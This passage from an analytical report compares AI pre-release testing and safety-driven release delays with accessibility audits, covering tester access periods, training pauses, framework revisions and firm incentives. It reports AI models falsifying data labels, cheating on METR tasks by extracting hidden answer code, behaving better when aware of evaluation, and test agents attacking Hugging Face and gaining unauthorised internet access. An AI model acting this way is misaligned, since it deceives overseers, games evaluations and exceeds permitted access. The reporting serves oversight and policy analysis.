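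Seven months later, Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra, and this time it reported results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with instructions explaining the harm false labels would cause, and found no falsification. The large number of runs was useful because a behaviour that occurs in 0.17% of runs has only about a 16% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰).

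According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra to be substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra's written reasoning often showed awareness of the evaluation. This awareness appeared in 41% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum. A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

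Running the same test another 10,000 times wouldn't solve this problem. Somebody has to invent a more convincing test, check that it works and perhaps start again. OpenAI can speed up the runs by giving Apollo more computing power, but that does much less to reduce the time people need to think.

A test can also stop working partway through an evaluation. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust. It didn't attribute this to a lack of time, but replacing tasks that a model can cheat on would take more than a week.

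### Is there a trend?

The testing periods in the table seem to grow until August 2025 and then shrink, but the apparent decline is partly due to a change of testers. METR did the testing in all six rows from before September 2025 and in none of those from 2026. The organisations in the 2026 rows do different work. SecureBio, for example, could run biology tests that it already had.

It is fairer to compare periods for the same tester and developer. METR had 12 and 6 days with OpenAI's models, then 7 days, then 15 days or three weeks, then three weeks, then two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute had less than a week, 8 days and 3 working days with Anthropic's models. Neither series steadily rises or falls, and each has only a few entries. The table is good evidence that access periods vary and rarely last four weeks, but not that they are getting shorter.

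The list also doesn't show whether GPT-4's testers had up to six months, as the Financial Times' sources claimed. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, but it didn't publish how long they had the model.

Undisclosed periods are a bigger limitation. METR lists 12 evaluations it did in partnership with developers, and Chen gives a length for only six. Two of the other six are more recent than Chen's latest entry. METR's report on one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, describes the access in some detail but not its length. The missing periods could be longer or shorter than the published ones.

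Developers also have some control over what testers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviews and approves testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. However, OpenAI included Apollo's complaint about time in its own system card for Astra.

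A table of testing periods also omits testers who got no access. Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026, although similar US organisations got it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A deadline may not have been the reason. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an earlier incident during testing, after which Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations, but also says that the institute had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, and that the reason for the change was unclear.

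### Should testers get longer?

Longer access can delay a release. Anthropic released version 5 of its models in June 2026 and version 5.1 at the start of September, so four weeks of outside testing on a finished model would take up about a third of the interval. The delay could be shorter than four weeks, because outsiders can work while the developer runs its own tests. Longer access also takes more staff time and gives outsiders more opportunity to leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these problems as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and a staff member who coordinates the testing.

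A harder objection is that models keep changing until shortly before release. If testers start four weeks before launch, the version they examine may differ too much from the one customers get. Testing early versions is still useful because the developer has time to fix what testers find, but someone then has to check the fixes. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that other outside testers had confirmed this. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final configuration, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

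Developers can also point out that testing continues after release. It has to, because customers find uses that no tester thought of, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend continuous monitoring, with further reviews after a new release or a serious incident. However, later testing can't prevent harm in the meantime, and a public model's safeguards can hinder it. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 after its release. The model refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, and some testers held back their private questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

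For some questions, testers need different access rather than more time. METR worries that future models might appear better behaved only because they have learned to avoid detection. It considers this "impossible to validate" in a traditional test before release, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had outsiders spend several weeks reviewing its experiments for gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, because few organisations had the equipment to repeat them. The reviewers' recommendations changed the final experiments.

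These arguments count against a fixed four weeks of testing for every release, but they don't justify three days for a model like Astra. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, so earlier results were a poor basis for judging it. A sensible schedule for such a model would give testers several weeks with early versions, then enough time with the final one to check what had changed.

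### An accessibility audit in the last week

Suppose the online shop hires an outside auditor a week before it launches its new checkout page. WCAG already lists the requirements, so the auditor doesn't have to invent any tests and may find the unlabelled card field on the first morning. The shop can then fix the field in the few days left, or launch with the fault and promise to repair it later.

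A late accessibility audit mainly leaves too little time to fix problems, while a week of outside testing on an AI model can also leave too little time to find them. Shops and AI developers can both make a last-minute fix that no outsider checks. But an auditor can recheck a form field in minutes, and so can anyone with a screen reader after the launch.

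## When has safety work delayed an AI model, and when has the rule been changed instead?

A developer whose model falls short of its safety rules can delay the model or change the rules. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and withheld a new model, and Anthropic postponed training its next one, both citing safety or security. During the previous fifteen months, both companies had also loosened their safety frameworks, partly because of what competitors might do.

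### OpenAI's first pause

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing were attacking Hugging Face. It stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates it to late July.

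On 6 August, after several days of tests on its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted network access.

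Smaller training runs continued under the new controls, but OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, about a month after the pause began. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the secure systems first, while much other work on Astra waited. This reversed the order in the checkout example, where the team finished the features first and gave accessibility whatever time was left.

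OpenAI did not quantify the effects of the pause, though it wrote that meeting the new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did estimate that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer would have to cut that work by about a sixth to fit in the monitoring (20/120 ≈ 17%). Over a year, this is like stopping the work for nearly nine weeks, so monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. The comparison is rough, because the monitoring covers only some of the company's work and the computing power it requires varies a lot between tasks.

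Astra came out in early September. Customers used it so heavily that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). When computing power is that scarce, a developer gives up sales or research to run its monitors.

The released model, Astra, did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some safety tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models working on very hard security tasks had a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

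OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, so the pause can't explain all of it. Despite the extra weeks, Apollo, an outside tester, still had only three days with a nearly final version. OpenAI seems to have spent the delay mainly on its own security, training and safeguards.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, another agent in OpenAI's tests got unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and paused training its most advanced models again. Kahn reports that it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had tested the system further with simulated attacks. The pause lasted 11 days.

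The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), adds that OpenAI stopped training its newest models, testing them and running them with tools, while ChatGPT and the public API kept running. OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run that had produced the agent. It planned to begin a new one with more alignment training, so it lost some finished work as well as time.

Kahn concludes that the security improvements OpenAI had announced in August were insufficient. The network controls clearly were, but the monitoring worked better. According to 北京商报, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The August delay therefore let OpenAI respond more quickly to this kind of failure, but didn't prevent one.

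On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

This is the best example of a release gate working at a frontier developer. OpenAI found a fault in a new model and withheld the model from customers the day before its annual developer conference, where a company would normally want something new to show. But that was also the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and the industry was under pressure to show restraint. Withholding this model probably also did less harm to OpenAI's business than withholding the first Astra would have, because OpenAI already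 had a new flagship on sale.

Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but disliked how much it depended on the company. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had made the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar" that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

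OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited about seven weeks for an update and had the earlier Astra in the meantime.

### Anthropic's delay

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in mid-August, Anthropic published a 186-page report saying it wouldn't have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

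Anthropic then changed course. After its models had broken into outside systems during tests, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and suspended non-essential training, according to 北京商报. In September its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that their work on preventing harm could keep up.

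Anthropic announced its longest delay on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the main phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation, which was that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. In particular, it wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

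Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model doesn't affect the models it already sells. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to other projects, including alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave no figure for the cost but called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

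Anthropic will also test a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait limits how quickly each generation of AI can speed up work on the next. Amodei wants a law that would initially set the period at 60 to 90 days.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | An incident during testing | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work, under stricter controls |
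| OpenAI, August | Astra's cybersecurity test results | Work on Astra that lacked the new controls | Work that met the new requirements |
| OpenAI, September | An incident during testing | Training and tool use by its newest models, for 11 days | ChatGPT and the public service for developers |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised behaviour | The release of that model | Sales of the earlier Astra |
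| Anthropic, November | A higher standard that it set for itself | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Other research and sales of current models |

Only one of these five delays held back a new model solely by stopping its release. The others interrupted training, testing or research. Accessibility has no real equivalent to those interruptions, because a half-built checkout page on a developer's computer can't hurt anyone.

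This also makes the delays hard to check. When Google published a safety report three weeks late, anyone could compare the dates. Anthropic hadn't published a date for starting to train its next model, so outsiders have to rely on Amodei's word that training would have begun in November. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted slowdowns that were "predictable" and "verifiable" across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions".

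### Changing the rules

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high" risk model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI also added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

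A reasonable argument for this competitor clause is that if criminals can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, withholding a similar one prevents little extra harm and loses the careful company customers. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks, called it part of a "race to the bottom".

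Adler pointed out that the same revision dropped the requirement to test fine-tuned versions of models. If the Financial Times' sources were right that OpenAI had been skipping these tests on newer models, the revision brought its rules into line with its practice. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad that it had updated the framework at all.

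OpenAI also stopped treating large-scale persuasion, such as propaganda, as a risk to test for before release. It said it would address this risk through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used the models. One outside researcher thought this sensible, because persuasion is hard to measure before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. A developer can therefore have good reasons to remove a risk from its framework. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models got closer to posing them.

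Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the new version withdrew the original commitment to pause training. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others continued without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

This argument holds only if the developer that pauses is more careful than those that continue, as Anthropic plainly believes it is. The argument is also stronger against an open-ended pause than a short one. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, even though Amodei thought its American competitors were only a few months away. The company evidently decided that a delay of this length was acceptable.

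Anthropic's case also shows that a company can still pause after withdrawing a promise to do so, but the withdrawal changes who decides. An employee who thinks the safeguards are inadequate can no longer point to a published rule and must instead persuade the company's leaders that a delay is worth it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

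The Future of Life Institute assessed the whole industry in July 2026, just before the first pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Axios doesn't report the reasons Google DeepMind and Meta gave for their changes.

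Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risks and chose several reviewers who share its concerns, so the grades may be harsh. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. However, the reviewers relied largely on companies' policies and disclosures, which are a limited guide to what a company will do. For example, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training within weeks of getting a C.

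By the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, the competitor clause and Anthropic's February revision look more like getting used to danger than learning, because both companies referred to what other developers might do.

OpenAI's changes in August 2026 look more like learning. It had found that a model could be dangerous while still in development, so it began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It also announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. That is a good reason to update the framework, but OpenAI was rewriting its rules while deciding whether Astra satisfied them. Outsiders will have to compare the old and new thresholds to tell whether the new framework is stricter.

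### Did the delays follow danger or a routine check?

Many responsible-AI staff have found that their companies act mainly after visible trouble. The two training pauses fit this pattern, because each came after OpenAI's agents had done something unauthorised on the internet.

OpenAI's own statements make the cause less clear in the first case. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also pointed to Astra's "Critical" rating, which under its framework committed it to pausing development. But the pause began in late July, before the 6 August finding, so the rating can't have prompted it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had said by 30 July that the break-in forced the company to pause training.

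The restrictions on Astra from 7 August are better evidence that a routine check can prompt action without an incident. OpenAI had written the framework in 2023, long before any of its models came near the threshold. It tested Astra, got a worrying result and applied restrictions within a day, although Astra had taken no part in the break-in. GPT-6.1 Astra also failed to meet a standard before OpenAI released it, and nobody has linked that model to a public incident. The only direct evidence about Anthropic's delay is Amodei's denial that an incident prompted it.

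However, these checks took place in unusual conditions. All of the delays came after the Hugging Face break-in had frightened people inside and outside the industry. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". More than a thousand staff at AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, governments were paying attention, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

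There is less evidence that the frameworks delayed models when there had been no public scare. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing in June 2025, as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology, but it did not halt any development over safety until late July 2026, when it paused training. Routine checks may also have caused short delays that no one announced. A company has little reason to disclose that it spent three extra days repairing a safeguard, so the known cases probably overrepresent delays that followed a public scare.

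Safety rules will be tested most if a year passes without a serious incident, because a rule that restrains a company only after an accident won't prevent the next one once people have relaxed. Freedman expected the length and strength of companies' efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment from inside a company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought it mattered more that developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards than that they fix a particular delay in advance.

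### What does a delay achieve?

Anthropic's six-week delay to one model pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two or three days in simulations by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying a training run while its research continues.

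The 14-day waiting period could have a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it in place the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

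Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached similar figures for superintelligence, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay its arrival by 37 days. They explain that researchers would use the previous, only slightly less capable model while they waited. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so the agreement doesn't confirm that the forecasting model is right. But if it is roughly right, even the 60-day wait would gain much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing.

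These estimates are about when dangerous abilities will arrive. Anthropic wanted to change that, but it also wanted to protect its model weights better before it had a more powerful model that someone could steal. If its engineers finish that work by January, the delay will have been useful even if the industry as a whole has barely slowed down. Similarly, an online shop that postpones a page for a week to label its form fields gets an accessible page, whatever other shops do.

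The benefit of a delay therefore depends on how much safety work gets done during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model built around this point. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of a catastrophe, defined as permanently losing control of AI, below a ceiling. It also promises that no advance in AI will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival country or company can't catch up.

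In Gan's numerical scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57. If the developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12, for a total of 30.

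The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's baseline (17.2/30 ≈ 0.57). At half the baseline, the safety work would take more than 34 months, so the regulator would have to accept either more danger or a longer delay. It has to make the promises without knowing whether it can keep them, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

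In one of Gan's plans, the developer does only safety research at first, then starts its original development schedule late. Growth in the supply of computing power partly makes up for the delay. In the scenario, the supply quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

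In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to keep both promises. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement, so the comparison is more useful for showing what a well-used delay might do than for predicting the risk.

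Gan's baseline also gives a rough idea of what the 2026 delays could have achieved. A developer that used all its computing power for safety research would reduce the danger by about 28% in six weeks (1 − 2^(−1.4/2.9)) and about 10% in two. Neither company did this. Anthropic moved some of its staff and continued other research, and OpenAI used much of its pause to secure its computers.

In Gan's model, a badly used delay could even increase the risk, because slowing down without making an AI model already in use safer prolongs the danger it poses. Lifland's objection is more basic. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that no American company or government can accept this without an agreement with China.

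### Mandatory accessibility reviews

About 48% of the professionals in Parthasarathy and colleagues' survey reported a mandatory accessibility review. But neither that survey nor the interview studies give the name, date and defect of any product that a company held back because disabled people couldn't use it. This evidence includes no accessibility case comparable to GPT-6.1 Astra, although accessibility has a much longer history.

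That is only weak evidence that such delays don't happen. Interviewers usually hide the names of companies and products. Companies also have little reason to announce that they postponed a page for two days to label a card field, whereas delaying a frontier model makes international news. OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. Accessibility delays could be common and leave no public record.

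Companies' responses to a failed product review are easier to compare. At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, a team whose product fell short needed an exemption, usually a temporary one. The guideline still applied to every other product, and the company knew that the exempted one still needed fixing. By contrast, once OpenAI dropped its requirement to test fine-tuned models, it no longer had to make up any tests it had missed.

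Companies can weaken an accessibility gate too. An online shop can't rewrite WCAG, but it can decide which faults are serious enough to stop a launch. Staff at the company in Moharana and colleagues' study weren't sure which faults were. A customer or outside auditor could still test the shop's page against the published standard and find the unlabelled field. For a frontier model, the developer's own framework is often the main standard outsiders have, so changing it can also remove the evidence that something is missing.

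## How do the incentives of accessibility and AI safety differ?

A firm that counts only its own losses will delay a release when the harm it expects to save itself is worth more than the delay costs. In symbols, it delays if:

Δ*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* × *t*

Here a delay of *t* weeks costs *c* per week and lowers the chance of harm by Δ*p*. The total harm in money is *L*, and the firm bears a share *s* of it. People outside the firm bear the rest, so the delay is worth Δ*p* × *L* to society as a whole.

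Suppose the online shop's new checkout page has a 50% chance of shutting out disabled customers for a year, and two weeks of testing and repairs would cut that chance to 10%. Suppose also that an AI developer could use two extra weeks to lower the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 2,000. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Checkout page | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of harm (Δ*p*) | 0.4 | 0.0005 |
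| Total harm (*L*) | $2 million | $1 trillion |
| Firm's share of the harm (*s*) | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Cost of a week's delay (*c*) | $200,000 | $50 million |
| Value of the delay to the firm | $20,000 | $50 million |
| Value of the delay to society | $800,000 | $500 million |
| Cost of a two-week delay | $400,000 | $100 million |

Both firms release on time, although in each case the delay would be worth more to society than it costs. The shop releases because it bears so little of the harm. Better evidence about the fault wouldn't change its decision. Even if it knew that the page would shut people out and that two weeks' work would prevent this (Δ*p* = 1), the delay would save it only $50,000. Even then, the shop would have to bear half the harm for the delay to pay for itself.

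The AI developer is much closer to delaying. It would delay if it bore slightly more than 20% of the harm, or if it thought the delay would lower the risk by slightly more than 1 in 1,000. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Two honest managers could apply the same rule to the same test results and reach opposite decisions, and a manager under pressure to release could easily settle on the lower estimate.

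### Who gets hurt, and how often?

An inaccessible checkout page does small, predictable harm from its first day, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 500 a year, a manager who stays for three years has a better than 99% chance of leaving before one happens. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites research suggesting that people sometimes round very small probabilities down to zero, and that managers have similar biases.

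Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also separates accidents that harm a firm's customers from those that harm outsiders. Customers pay less for a product that might hurt them, which gives the firm some reason to protect them, but outsiders have no such influence. By this reasoning, the market should give firms more reason to work on accessibility than to prevent AI disasters, because a blind shopper is a potential customer. In practice this incentive is weak, because shops hardly notice the lost sales.

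Experts on AI also think that the people most vulnerable to its risks are not the ones who should address them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and showed them one another's reasoning. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

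The experts also estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would lead to catastrophic harm within five years if current practice continued. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. But they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, so the combined chance implied by the experts' estimates is lower, but the estimates are still more useful for ranking the risks than for forecasting them.

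### Can the firm repair the fault after release?

Releasing first and repairing later can be the right decision for a checkout page, even from society's point of view. Suppose the $2 million of harm builds up evenly over 50 weeks, at $40,000 a week. If the shop launches on time and repairs the page two weeks later, customers suffer at most $80,000 of harm, while a two-week delay would cost $400,000.

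This holds only if the shop keeps its promise, and it has little reason to hurry because it bears 2.5% of the harm, or $1,000 for each week the fault remains. An engineer's time on the next feature is probably worth more than that, which is one reason deferred accessibility work piles up.

AI developers can also repair some faults after release by retraining a model, tightening the classifiers around it or withdrawing it from their own servers. But they can't take back a model once anyone can download its weights, and they can't undo a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between a severe catastrophe that civilisation could recover from and one that permanently removes the means of recovery, though they don't estimate how likely either is. Where a fault could lead to permanent harm, a plan to fix it in the next version is much less useful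 than the same plan for an inaccessible checkout page.

A shared standard also affects what a firm gains from careful work. A shop can show that it meets WCAG, but an AI developer that spends two more weeks on tests has trouble proving that its model is safer than a rival's. The extra care therefore delays the release and may earn the developer little credit. Most home pages have poor accessibility, which suggests that firms also gain little from being able to prove compliance unless someone asks for proof.

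### Does safety help to sell the product?

AI safety has a commercial advantage over accessibility because some safety work improves the product for the customers who pay most. A bank won't hand important work to a model that produces made-up figures. Trout points out that such errors slow the adoption of AI in finance, so a developer that fixed them would gain a large lead over its rivals. Accessibility can also bring in customers, but many accessibility professionals say that employers doubt it is worth the money.

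The bank is buying reliability, though. It gains nothing directly when the model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. A developer could spend heavily on what it sincerely calls safety while putting most of the money into the part that customers notice.

Trout thinks this is happening, and cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples included biased decisions as well as larger dangers, about as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer wanted a "much" higher one. Trout concludes that developers especially neglect catastrophic risks. The change of wording is weak evidence for that, and the researchers weren't describing any company's budget.

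Some safety research also helps competitors. If one developer finds a better way to monitor its models, others can copy the idea without paying for the failed attempts. This benefits the public but weakens each company's reason to pay for the research. By contrast, the accessibility methods for labelling a form field are already public and cheap.

AI developers have a reason to care about one another's safety that online shops lack when it comes to accessibility. People don't give up online shopping because one shop's form doesn't work with a screen reader, but after a disaster at one AI company, all of them could lose customers and face strict regulation. The American nuclear industry went through this after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its companies realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute to inspect their plants. Membership later became a condition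 of buying cover from the industry's own insurer.

A shared reputation is a weaker incentive than it may seem. Each company wants the others to be careful, but if it neglects safety itself, its rivals will bear part of the reputational damage. The nuclear companies organised only after an accident, and Trout notes that they also faced a regulator that could revoke their licences.

### What do leaders, staff and investors want?

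The heads of AI companies have said they fear their own technology, which is rare in business and has no counterpart in accessibility. According to Trout, Anthropic's Amodei in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%. OpenAI's Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In the invented example, a leader who counts the whole $1 trillion loss, instead of only the company's tenth, would accept the delay because $500 million is more than $100 million.

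Fear can also make a leader go faster. Trout suggests that the people in charge believe whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future. A leader who believes this, and trusts rivals less, may conclude that the safest course is to win. Well-meaning developers can also make mistakes. If five of them each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

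Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that researchers and other staff at AI companies who have direct knowledge of unreleased models fear that executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to its delay in pretraining.

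AI staff have unusual power to act on such worries. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes companies competing for leading researchers with ever-larger pay packages. In California, as Trout explains, contracts can't stop staff from leaving for a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit, and he was soon back in charge. Staff can evidently overrule a board, but they used their power then to restore a chief executive, not to slow a release. Most accessibility professionals have far less influence and can't count on designers and engineers to follow their advice.

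Investors mostly push AI developers to move quickly. In 2025 they valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its latest annual revenue, and Elon Musk's xAI at about 800 times its revenue. These valuations make sense only if the companies grow enormously. Trout also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about one and a half times its revenue on research and development in 2024. A company in that position depends on new investment, and investors may withhold it if the company falls behind.

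These figures are old for such a fast-growing industry, and Anthropic has since gone public, though that doesn't necessarily relieve the pressure. Trout quotes research on dangerous technologies which found that companies struggle to prioritize very rare accidents when managers change jobs every few years and investors watch quarterly results. An online shop has investors too, but they are unlikely to leave because a checkout page launches two weeks late.

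### Losses larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it is worth, which limits its incentive to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose the AI developer in the example is worth $60 billion, roughly Anthropic's value in early 2025. Its share of the $1 trillion loss would be $100 billion, but it could lose only $60 billion before going bankrupt. The two-week delay is therefore worth $30 million to the company (0.0005 × $60 billion). If the disaster were ten times as bad, the delay would be worth $5 billion to society, but its value to the company would still be $30 million.

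Economists call a firm in this position "judgment-proof", because a court can't make it pay in full. Such a firm also has little reason to buy enough insurance. Fairly priced insurance against a 1 in 2,000 chance of being held liable for the whole $1 trillion would cost $500 million. Without insurance, the company's own expected loss is $30 million, so it would be paying the other $470 million to protect the victims.

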